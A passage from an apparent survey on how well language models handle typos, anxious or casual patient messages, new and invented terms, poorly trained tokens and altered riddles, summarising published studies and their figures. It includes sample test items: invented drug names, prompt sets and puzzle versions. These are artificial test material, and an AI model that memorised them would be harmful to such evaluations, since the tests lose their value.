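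The program could replace only words from a prepared list, so it may also have left many of the questions unchanged. On the commonsense questions, none of the eleven models gained or lost more than one correct answer out of 128. A better test would use only questions that depend on the replaced word, such as one about a chemical process in which "oxidation" has become "participation".

The less realistic errors cause the larger losses. Mibayashi and Ohshima's program replaced vowels with random vowels and consonants with random consonants, regardless of where the keys are on the keyboard, and it swapped letters at random positions. Writers also see the converted text before they send it. They are likely to notice and retype a string of nonsense, but a real word with the right sound is easier to miss. So the errors that did little damage in the test may be the ones that reach a model most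 often.

Speech recognition produces similar errors, because a recogniser normally chooses among real words that sound alike. If a patient says "I can't feel my feet" and the transcript reads "I can feel my feet", the sentence is ordinary and correctly spelled, so neither the spelling nor the context reveals the mistake. Mibayashi and Ohshima mention READIN, a Chinese benchmark that includes speech-recognition errors and mistakes in typing by pronunciation. Testers using such a benchmark should separate items where the context reveals the error from those where only the recording could.

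### Patient messages

Unlike exam questions, everyday messages may contain typos and be anxious, rambling or all in lower case. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how such features affect medical advice from language models. They used 61 messages to cancer specialists, each with a summary of the patient's case written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine altered versions of each message, including changes to the patient's gender, and gave them to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

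Each model gave free-form advice, and Llama 3 8B then extracted the answers to three questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or other medical resource. The models' answers vary from one run to the next, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a typo, so Gourabathina and colleagues also asked about the unaltered messages more than once and subtracted that variation.

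The table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the variation between runs. The last column covers only messages for which clinicians supplied an answer, so its figures can exceed those in the previous column.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
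| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos made the advice less stable but did not clearly shift it towards managing at home, since the 1.0 was not statistically significant. Colourful wording, such as "Oh god, I've developed a rash", had the largest effects and pushed the advice towards less care. But the margins of error for typos and colourful wording overlap in the first column, so the difference in stability is less certain than it looks from the averages.

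Putting the text in lower case leaves every word correctly spelled, yet it changed the advice almost as often as typos did. Much of the effect of typos may therefore come from a general sensitivity to small changes in the input rather than from misread words. To distinguish these causes, a tester could also ask the model to list the patient's symptoms. If it lists "rash" correctly and still changes its advice, it has not misread the word.

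The typos in this experiment were crude. A program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, producing strings such as "feWw" and "somekthing". At that rate, about one five-letter word in seven contains an error. Typos like those people make might have less effect. The results for extra spaces are harder to trust because the published example also contains stray words: "I've dev male eloped a rash". If the test messages did too, the stray words may have affected the advice more than the spaces did.

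Another problem is that changing a message's tone can change its meaning. "I think I've developed a rash" doesn't mean quite the same as "I've developed a rash", and a careful doctor might respond differently. Llama 3 8B also rewrote the messages for tone, and it may have introduced other changes. A typo doesn't change what the patient means, so it is more reasonable to expect the same advice.

In a further test with 1,333 clinical cases, Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often the models reached the right diagnosis. When the models received the whole case at once, typos reduced accuracy by 7.0 points, while lowercase text and swapping the patient's gender each reduced it by 7.7. It is odd that such different changes have such similar effects, which may share a cause that has little to do with wording. Running the unaltered cases through the same procedure a second time would show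 how much accuracy varies without any changes.

A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared models with doctors but changed only gender and tone. Three of its ten physicians judged each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. In the headline results, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points with colourful wording. But the researchers changed the tone of only two of the four sets of cases, so that figure partly compares different cases.

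A fairer comparison matched each altered case with its original and kept only the pairs in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o then lost an average of 3.6 points across changes of gender and tone, and Qwen 2.5 32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' stability is expected, since the pairs were selected for it. The models' losses still matter, because the physicians saw no reason to change their recommendation in these cases.

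The two studies also found errors in opposite directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages led the models to recommend less care, while in *Sense and Sensitivity* the models recommended too much. The 2025 study extracted decisions from free-form advice, whereas the 2026 study asked for yes-or-no answers. Both used messages to cancer specialists and questions from Reddit, but the 2026 study added two more sets of cases and tested different models. Testers should therefore use the finished system's prompt and not assume that a certain tone always makes a model more or less cautious.

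Since an anxious patient may also type badly, it makes sense to test both features together. Each message would need four versions:

| | No typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral wording** | "I've had a rash for two days." | "I've had a rssh for two days." |
| **Anxious wording** | "I'm really scared, I've had a rash for two days." | "I'm really scared, I've had a rssh for two days." |

Comparing across a row gives the effect of the typo, and comparing down a column gives the effect of tone. If the typo does more harm in the second row than in the first, each feature increases the harm done by the other, an effect that testing them separately would miss.

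### Reasoning models and newer systems

In the Japanese results, models that reason at length before answering were no more robust to typos than the others, although they can reconsider a damaged word. The three reasoning models, all versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, lost an average of 6.0 points when letters were swapped and 8.4 when they were replaced. The other eight models lost 4.3 and 6.2. Relative to their scores on text without typos, both groups lost roughly 8% from swaps and 11% from replacements.

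Mibayashi and Ohshima limited the reasoning models to 1,024 tokens, so some may have run out. One of the three also gained 3.7 points, or 14 of 384 questions, when letters and digits appeared in their wide form, which should make no difference. A single model's score can therefore move that much for reasons unrelated to misreading.

Zhao and colleagues tested harder reasoning with 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in five languages. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased in Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The largest model held up best, but its accuracy still fell at the higher error rates. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points of the accuracy in its language, so small differences mean little.

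None of these experiments included a frontier model released in 2026. The losses persist in small open models, including those that reason, but their size in the strongest current systems is unknown. The Gemma results give some reason to expect smaller percentage losses, but the Qwen results show that a larger model size alone does not guarantee them. Anyone who plans to use a frontier model has to test it directly, at a realistic error rate and with enough tokens to finish its reasoning. A model that handles those typos well could still fail on typos chosen to do the most harm.

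## Testing with rare, new and invented terms

A model that reads "buttwr" as "butter" has corrected a mistake, but a rare or new term needs no correction because the writer chose it and spelled it correctly. If the model has learned little about the term, its answer has to come from the parts of the word or the surrounding text. A wrong answer can mean that the model never learned the meaning, or that it did but the context overrode it.

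### Three questions about one term

A tester can tell these failures apart by asking about the same term three times: alone, in a helpful context and in a misleading one. Each question needs its own conversation, or earlier answers become part of the context for later questions.

*NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) tests models on new English words and phrases. One of them is "angel shot", a code customers use to tell a bartender that they feel unsafe and need help. A model defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

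| Context | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None | "What is an angel shot?" |
| Helpful | "Her date wouldn't let go of her arm. She got away to the bar and asked for an angel shot, and the bartender called security. What did she ask for?" |
| Misleading | "She finished her margarita, looked along the row of bottles and asked for an angel shot. What did she ask for?" |

The right answer is "help" each time. In the misleading context, the tester should also accept an answer that mentions both the code and a drink, since a bar could sell a drink by that name. The pattern of answers then suggests what went wrong:

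| Alone | Helpful context | Misleading context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | help | help | The model knows the term and holds on to its meaning |
| help | help | a drink | The context overrode what the model knew |
| a drink | help | a drink | The model doesn't know the term but can infer it |
| a drink | a drink | a drink | The model doesn't know the term, and the word "shot" outweighs the context |
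| "I don't know" | probably help | "I don't know" | The model doesn't know the term and admits it |

The answer "a drink" in the misleading context is evidence about the effect of context only if the model gave the right meaning when asked about the term alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model defines 60 of 100 terms correctly and misreads 45 in misleading contexts, including 15 it had defined correctly. The context overrode the model's knowledge in at most 15 of 60 cases, or 25%, and the other 30 errors involve terms it never knew. The true number may be lower than 15 because answers vary between runs. If the model gets five of the 60 terms wrong when the tester simply asks about them alone again, the context probably accounts for only about ten of the 15 errors.

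### Words newer than the training data

The early evidence on rare words concerned gaps in what models knew. Schick and Schütze (2019) showed in *Rare Words* that BERT struggled to understand rare words despite its huge training set. BERT splits most rare words into several tokens, so they first had to find a single vector that could stand in for those tokens. They then adapted a method that learns an embedding for each rare word, which substantially improved BERT's understanding.

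New words are an extreme case, since a model may never have seen them. Zheng and colleagues collected 2,505 words and phrases that emerged around 2020 to 2023 and sorted them into three types. Some name a new concept, like "long covid". Others combine existing parts, like "doomscrolling", which means spending too much time reading bad news online. The rest are old words with a new meaning, like "ice" for a petrol or diesel car parked in a charging space for electric cars.

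One paired test compared 100 sentences containing new words with versions that used a common word in place of each new one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation systems translated 34% to 47% of the original sentences correctly into Chinese, and 67% to 73% of the versions with common words. The common words were not synonyms, because true synonyms for new words are often long and awkward, so the two versions differ somewhat in content as well as vocabulary. But the gap is large, and it persisted for words that emerged before 2020.

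Zheng and colleagues also used three other tasks to check how well GPT-4 knew each of the 100 words. It translated 53% of the sentences well when it had passed all three tasks for the word, 35% when it had failed one, and 31% when it had failed more. So missing knowledge explains part of the problem, but even on words it knew, GPT-4 fell well short of the usual 67% to 73%. Chinese may have had no established equivalent for some of these words. GPT-4 may have translated others part by part, as one system did when it turned "doomscrolling" into something like "doom rolling".

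Models tended to give literal definitions and translations of old words with new meanings. These words also complicate the three questions. "Frozen water" is a correct answer to "What is ice?", so the tester has to ask what "ice" means among drivers of electric cars. This gives the model some context, but without it the question tests the old meaning.

The benchmark covers only part of the three-question test. The model must give 750 definitions without context and, in 750 passages, choose the missing word from six options. A model that can choose "doomscrolling" to fill a gap may still not understand the word when it reads it in a passage, and none of these tasks puts the new word in a misleading context.

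Benchmarks of new words also go out of date. Words from 2020 to 2023 are no longer new to most current models. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) covers more recent Chinese coinages, but it draws them from public websites such as Moegirlpedia, so the training data of later models may include the explanations. Testing with truly unfamiliar words requires terms that first appeared after the model's training data ended, or invented ones.

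### Two names for the same drug

Swapping a drug's generic name for its brand name tests a model on a rarer word without changing the meaning. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in the questions and answer options of two medical exam benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA. They took the name pairs, such as ibuprofen and Advil, from a public database of drug names. Two physicians repeatedly reviewed the edited questions and removed those that no longer made sense, which left 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

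Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and by 1% to 10% depending on the model. Llama 3 70B, one of the better open models of the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models scored over 97% when Gallifant and colleagues asked them directly to match brand names with generic names. These models had this knowledge but did not always apply it in exam questions. Nothing in the questions was misleading, so this is a third kind of failure, distinct from missing knowledge and the pull of context.

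Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, and found overlapping passages for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those from MedMCQA. But accuracy fell less on MedQA, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation made models fragile. Memorisation may instead hide the fragility, because a model could recognise a MedQA question from its other words and recall the answer whatever the drug is called.

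They also tested OLMo 1.7 7B, a model trained only on Dolma. It lost no accuracy on MedQA and three points on MedMCQA. This looks like the same pattern, but the model had little accuracy to lose on MedQA, where it scored only 31% and guessing would give 20% to 25%.

These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. A later study, *When helpfulness backfires*, used the same drug names to show that models go along with illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge to spot the flaw. Both studies support asking about a term alone before using it in a longer question, because otherwise a tester can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

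### Invented drugs with real endings

Drug names contain two clues that can be tested separately. Standard endings show a drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins, while the stem identifies the particular drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names by attaching real endings to meaningless stems, as in "dimicillin". For comparison, they also made entirely meaningless names, such as "dimiglimto". They asked ten models what each drug was and whether it was effective for a given condition.

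Models accepted the names with real endings far more readily than the meaningless ones, and usually treated dimicillin as an antibiotic. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, accepted invented names most readily, and often treated even the meaningless ones as real medicines. The effect also appeared with "tablecillin", although "table" is a familiar word with no medical meaning. But in a closer look at two models, few endings produced the effect reliably with all ten stems that Mo and colleagues tried, so a test needs more than one invented name per ending.

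To find out how much models rely on endings with real drugs, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name. Let $p_{\text{real}}$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer for the real name, $p_{\text{ending}}$ the probability when only the ending is real, $p_{\text{stem}}$ when only the stem is real, and $p_{\text{none}}$ when neither is. The share due to the ending alone is

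$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

and the share that appears only when the correct stem and ending occur together is

$$\text{holistic score} = \frac{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{stem}} + p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Both scores are averages over ten sets of meaningless replacements. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for "ampicillin", 0.70 for "dimicillin", 0.20 for "ampiglimto" and 0.10 for "dimiglimto" (invented numbers). The affix score is then 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and the holistic score is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. The stem alone contributes the remaining 0.125. This model would get "ampicillin" right mostly because of the affix "-cillin".

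The table shows how the 653 real drugs divided in three models. The shares don't add up to 100% because some drugs depended on the stem or on a mixture.

| Model and task | Mainly the ending | Whole name | No reliable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, choosing a definition | 18% | 18% | 59% |
| Olmo 3 7B, yes-or-no question | 12% | 26% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, choosing a definition | 32% | 24% | 38% |
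| Qwen 2.5 7B, yes-or-no question | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| Meditron3 7B, choosing a definition | 31% | 23% | 37% |
| Meditron3 7B, yes-or-no question | 6% | 15% | 73% |

"No reliable signal" means that the model's answer to the real name did not differ consistently from its answer to a meaningless one. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) presents the figures for Olmo 3 as a lack of drug-specific knowledge. That is reasonable for many of the drugs, but the measure can also miss knowledge. Meditron3 answered yes to nearly every name, real or not, so a yes to a real drug could not be distinguished from a yes to a meaningless name. A drug also falls into this category if the difference is large on average but varies a lot between replacements.

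Relying on a drug name's ending can produce a substitution error. Olmo 3's affix score for antazoline, an antihistamine, was 2.27, meaning a meaningless stem with the right ending raised the probability of the answer more than the real name did. In its free-form answer, the model confused antazoline with the decongestant naphazoline and described how that drug works. But it correctly described minocycline, whose holistic score was 0.76. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are. The rarer a drug was in the training text, the more Olmo 3's choice of definition tended to depend on the name's ending.

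The models' explanations did not reliably show what they had relied on. Mo and colleagues took 70 drug names whose endings were decisive, replaced the stems, and asked for an explanation with each answer. Qwen chose the definition that fitted the ending 41 times but mentioned the ending in only eight of those answers. Meditron3 mentioned it in two out of 42, and Olmo 3 in 12 out of 26.

Other names mislead models too. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on names to identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs. Mo and colleagues report that *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Both the name and the other entries in the list can lead a model to make this mistake, so a tester should also ask about each name alone.

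### Invented details in clinical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York, ran the largest test of a single invented term in an otherwise ordinary text. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, they wrote 300 patient cases, each with one laboratory test, clinical sign or disease that doesn't exist. Physicians checked the cases, and six models then responded to each one under three conditions, giving 5,400 answers. An answer failed if it elaborated on the invented term, for example by explaining what the imaginary test result meant.

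With default settings, 66% of the answers failed. Adding a caution to the prompt reduced this to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, made no significant difference. Shorter versions of the cases produced slightly more failures than longer ones. Omar and colleagues also report failure rates of 50% to 82% across models and prompts. This range presumably excludes the runs with the caution, since GPT-4o's 23% is well below it.

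Mount Sinai's press release *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. It quotes a senior author as saying that the caution cut errors nearly in half, but the average reduction was a third. For GPT-4o, it was more than half.

The caution may have made the models better at recognising inventions, or it may have made them more likely to flag anything as doubtful. All 300 cases contained an invention, so the results fit either explanation. A tester should give the same caution with cases that contain a rare but genuine finding and check whether the models start to flag that finding as doubtful.

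The experiment also doesn't show why the models elaborated on the invented test. The surrounding case may have led them to do so, or they might have explained the test just as confidently if asked about it alone. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, come closer to answering this. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions about orthodontics. In 20 questions, the subject itself was invented, and in another 25, a realistic clinical question contained an invented detail, such as a nonexistent bracket system named among real ones.

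An answer counted as clinically consequential if acting on it could change a patient's treatment. This applied to 29% of answers to direct questions about an invented term and 25% of answers to questions that included one as a detail in a realistic setting, so the setting made little difference. However, the two sets of questions used different invented terms. A paired test would have used each term in both kinds of question.

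For the 55 questions without an invention, the figure was 1.8%. Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge that part of this difference comes from the scoring, because an answer could count as describing an invented treatment protocol only if the question contained an invention.

Their figures on hedging are more direct evidence of whether models notice an unfamiliar term. A program searched each answer for 36 expressions of uncertainty and found at least one in 50 of the 225 answers (22%) to questions with an invented term. Claude Opus 4.5 hedged in 42% of its answers to these questions and Llama 3.3 70B in 9%. From their counts, only seven of the 275 answers to the other questions (about 2.5%) contained such an expression. The models therefore showed some ability to tell invented terms from real ones, but they usually gave no sign of doubt about the invented ones. A list of phrases can miss a flat "that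 device doesn't exist", so anyone who copies this method should also count plain denials. All five models have since had successors, whose rates may differ.

The wording around an invented term may also matter. In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that professional, clinical language made models more likely to accept false statements, based on a test of 20 models with more than three million queries. That test used false claims rather than invented terms, but it would be easy to put the same invented term in a formal note and a casual message and compare the responses.

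An invented term becomes less useful for testing once enough people have written about it. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes bixonimania, a made-up condition that several chatbots might have offered as an explanation for sore eyes. A model can learn from text about such a term either that the disease exists or that it is a hoax, and neither answer reveals much about how the model handles an unknown word. Testers should therefore invent new terms, search for them online before using them, and keep them private.

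### Learning a word from its definition

If the prompt defines a word, that word need not have appeared in the model's training data. *WinoDict* (2022) tests whether models can use such definitions to work out what a pronoun refers to. In a made-up example of this kind, the prompt defines "sprell" as "too big", and the model has to identify what was sprell in "The cat didn't fit in the basket because it was sprell". Larger models did better, but they still scored well below humans and below their own results on the original sentences, which used ordinary words.

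Researchers can also invent a whole subject. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) wrote textbooks and exam questions about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, to separate reasoning from memorised medical knowledge.

A test is harder when the definition contradicts what the word's form suggests. If the prompt defines "dimicillin" as a drug for high blood pressure, a model that still calls it an antibiotic has followed the ending "-cillin" instead of the definition. A word like "sprell" can't reveal this error because its form doesn't suggest any particular meaning.

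### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

The tokenizer splits most rare words into several pieces, which have well-trained embeddings. A few strings have their own token but hardly ever appear in the training data, so that token's embedding is poorly trained. This can happen when developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, or remove some of the text before training. For example, a username that appears thousands of times in the first collection can get its own token but be almost absent from the second.

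If a model rarely or never saw a token in training, the token's embedding stays close to its random starting value or shrinks towards zero, so it carries almost no information about the word. The model can't use the letters either, because it receives the string as a single unit, so it may be unable to repeat a word that is in the prompt. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described in a 2023 blog post.

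In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) set out to detect these tokens automatically. A tester with access to a model's weights can look for embeddings that resemble those of tokens known to be unused, then ask the model to repeat each suspect token. The repetition test is needed because an unusual embedding doesn't prove that the model will misread the token. The tester should also leave out tokens that contain only part of a character, since no one could type them as words.

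For closed models, whose weights are not public, *AnomaLLMy* (2024) uses the model's confidence instead. A token is suspect if the model spreads its probability thinly when responding to that token alone. Low confidence has other causes too, so these tokens also need the repetition test.

It is uncertain how many such tokens remain in the models released in 2026. A new tokenizer can remove old ones and add others, so a list made for one model is of little use for the next. Very few ordinary messages contain one, but they are worth checking for in a system that handles usernames, product codes or program text. Unlike failures with new words, failures with these tokens are not caused by reliance on context, and a helpful sentence around the token may hide them.

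### When a model should admit that it does not know

Good readers routinely infer the meanings of unfamiliar words, and a model that does the same with "angel shot" or "futtock" is behaving as it should. Ai2 similarly argues that the endings of drug names carry information, and that relying on them is a concern only when it replaces knowledge of the particular drug. By this argument, a model that takes dimicillin for an antibiotic has made a sensible guess, the same one a medically trained person would make.

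The guess is sensible, but models tend to add much more to it than it supports. Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers in which a model had treated an invented drug as real. In 79% of them, at least some of the claims were true of a real drug, which suggests that the model had attributed that drug's properties to the invented one. Most answers that treated a nonexistent drug as real expressed no uncertainty, so a reader could not tell that the claims were based on a few letters at the end of a name.

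How much a model may infer about an unknown term depends on the question. Suppose a note says "started dimicillin for pneumonia". If asked what kind of drug it is, the model can answer that the name and the illness both suggest a penicillin, provided it adds that it doesn't know the drug. If the patient is allergic to penicillin, the same guess is worth passing on as a warning, because checking a false alarm takes only a phone call. But neither the name nor the note indicates the maximum daily dose, so if asked for that, the model should say that it doesn't know. The unknown drug doesn't affect a question about the patient's age, though the model might still mention that it doesn't recognize the name. In general, a model should admit that it doesn't know a term whenever its answer depends on a fact about the term that neither the word nor the text supplies.

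A test that uses invented terms also has to include real rare ones. Otherwise a model that answers "I don't know" to every unusual term would get full marks. There is some evidence of a trade-off between rejecting invented terms and recognising real ones. When Mo and colleagues had models reason step by step before answering, the models accepted fewer invented drugs but also recognised slightly fewer real ones.

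The answer key should also distinguish "I don't know this drug" from "this drug doesn't exist". Mo and colleagues used a multiple-choice task that offered only the second. That answer would be false for a drug approved after the model's training ended. The model can't distinguish such a drug from an invented one by its name, but "I don't know this drug" is correct for both.

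## Testing with ordinary words that contradict a familiar text

A model can also misread a text in which every word is common and correctly spelled. If someone changes one word of a well-known riddle so that the usual answer no longer fits, the model may make a substitution error and give the usual answer anyway. Unlike "futtock" or "dimicillin", the new word is common, so a tester can rule out missing vocabulary and look for other causes.

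### One puzzle in three versions

A model may get an altered puzzle wrong because it can't solve it, not because it is relying on the original. To distinguish these causes, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) adds a third version with the same logic as the altered one but a different setting. In one of the puzzles, chameleons of three colours live on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

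| Version | Starting numbers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons | no |
| Altered | 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons | yes |
| Reworded | 31 Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when they meet | yes |

The original takes some thought. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero, so their difference must also be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of them to zero. The altered version is much easier, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off, making all 47 maroon after 15 meetings. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off in the same way.

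A model that answers "no" about the chameleons but "yes" about the football fans can follow the easy argument, so the original puzzle probably caused its mistake. If it gets both wrong, it may not be able to solve the puzzle in any setting. Malek and colleagues altered 97 well-known puzzles and reworded 64 of them. Every model they tested did better on the reworded puzzles than on the altered ones, and the models often reused steps from the solution to the harder original.

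Rewording could also make a puzzle easier for reasons unrelated to memory. A fourth version would check this by putting the hard puzzle in the new setting, for example with 29 Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 33 Chelsea fans, where the answer is "no". It would also expose a model that answers "yes" to any puzzle about football fans.

A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about the altered puzzle reveals little by itself about the cause of the error, because it always matches the answer to the original. If the tester instead asks for the smallest number of meetings, "14" suggests an arithmetic slip, and "it's impossible" suggests that the model answered the original puzzle.

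### Frontier models on altered riddles

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent direct test. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive on Friday, spend three days in town and still leave on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday. The researchers gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each saw six items.

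| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of the errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals. This doesn't mean that people resist a familiar answer better than models do, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which the participant already knew the riddle. They excluded only eight of 600 trials for this reason, so hardly anyone had a remembered answer to resist. A fairer comparison would test people who know the originals.

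Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% across both kinds of riddle and had the smallest drop, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in more than a third of its answers to altered riddles.

The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to reason. Fascendini and colleagues also report that no model used an extended reasoning mode, although they explicitly disabled it only for Qwen 3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. The test therefore measured quick answers, and the same models might do better with more time to reason.

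*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models with reasoning switched on, but on a different kind of task. Its calculations look routine but break a condition on which the standard method depends. The researchers worked out in advance which wrong numbers that method would produce. Reasoning narrowed the gap for every model but did not close it, and in the clearest case seven of nine configurations returned exactly the predicted wrong answer. This is strong evidence that the models applied the standard method, since a random slip would hardly ever produce the same numbers. But the models were following a familiar method rather than a familiar text, so the result may not carry over to riddles.

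No published test of altered riddles appears to cover the models released since then, as of October 2026. Anyone testing a current model will have to write new items, because Fascendini and colleagues and Malek and colleagues have both put their data online, and later models may have learned the altered versions along with the originals.

### Altered school problems and medical cases

The largest drops were reported in early 2025, for models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Across 23 models, accuracy was an average of 52 percentage points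 lower on the altered problems.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with a statement that the wording is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

Reasoning did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the altered problems. The scores in the first column are high partly because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve.

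In 32 of the altered problems, the correct answer is that no solution exists. A model could read every word correctly and still fail these by treating every school problem as solvable. On these problems, o1 scored 13.75%. Excluding them raises its score on the altered problems from 30% to about 34%, so this tendency explains only a small part of its drop in score.

GPT-4o marked all the answers, although it solved only 21% of the altered problems itself. A tester who uses a model as a judge should check a sample of its marks by hand, especially where an answer matches the original problem's solution.

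Well-known cases in medical ethics raise the same problem, with more at stake. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues altered such cases for *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). According to Mount Sinai, Soffer concluded that small changes to familiar cases had exposed "blind spots that clinicians can't afford". In an invented example, the textbook patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, but the altered patient accepts it. A model that discusses how to respect his refusal has answered the textbook case, and following its answer could delay the treatment he agreed to.

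The three-version design also works here. The tester would put the same decision in a case unlike the textbook one, such as a patient who accepts dialysis after a climbing accident. If the model handles that case correctly, it can apply the concept of consent, and the familiar story probably caused its error on the altered textbook case. Clinical notes rarely follow a textbook case word for word, so failure rates on altered cases are a poor estimate of how often models make this error in practice.

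### Three explanations for the familiar answer

A model might give the familiar answer because it recalls the answer along with the riddle, assumes that the user misquoted the riddle, or overlooks the changed word. Each of these causes would produce different results when the tester changes the conditions.

| Explanation | Reworded puzzle | User states that the wording is deliberate | Model must list the facts before answering |
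|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | mostly right | often still wrong | lists the new fact but may not use it |
| Assumed misquotation | right | right | lists the new fact and may question it |
| Careless reading | about as many errors as before | fewer errors | fewer errors |

Guessing that the user misquoted a riddle can be reasonable. Suppose that for every person who deliberately asks about 15 purple chameleons, ten others meant to type 13 (the ratio is invented). By the noisy-channel rule, the odds are then 10 to 1 that the user wants the answer to the original. Even so, the best reply would answer the question as written and add that the well-known version has 13. An answer key should give full marks to that reply, but not to a bare "no", which answers the original riddle without telling the user.

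To test this explanation, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct as written and that they should follow the literal meaning. Scores on altered problems rose by only about 5 points on average, although o1 gained 11. When the original problems came with the same instruction, the gap between original and altered problems was still about 44 points. Assuming a misquotation therefore seems to explain only a minority of the errors, unless the models kept treating the altered problems as misquoted despite the instruction. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals from 82% to 44%, and Yan and colleagues found that it often made models too strict about a problem's wording.

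Models sometimes state that they suspect a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that read the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Another model changed "permanently infertile" rabbits to temporarily infertile ones, which restored the well-known problem of how fast rabbits multiply. Neither phrase is a plausible typo, so a guess that the user misquoted the problem would be hard to defend.

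There is good evidence that models fail on altered riddles partly because they remember the originals. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could continue a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. One step up their memorisation scale multiplied the odds of solving the altered riddle by 0.76, which would lower a model's chance of solving it from 50.7% to about 44%. If the well-remembered riddles were just easier or clearer, models should have done better on both versions.

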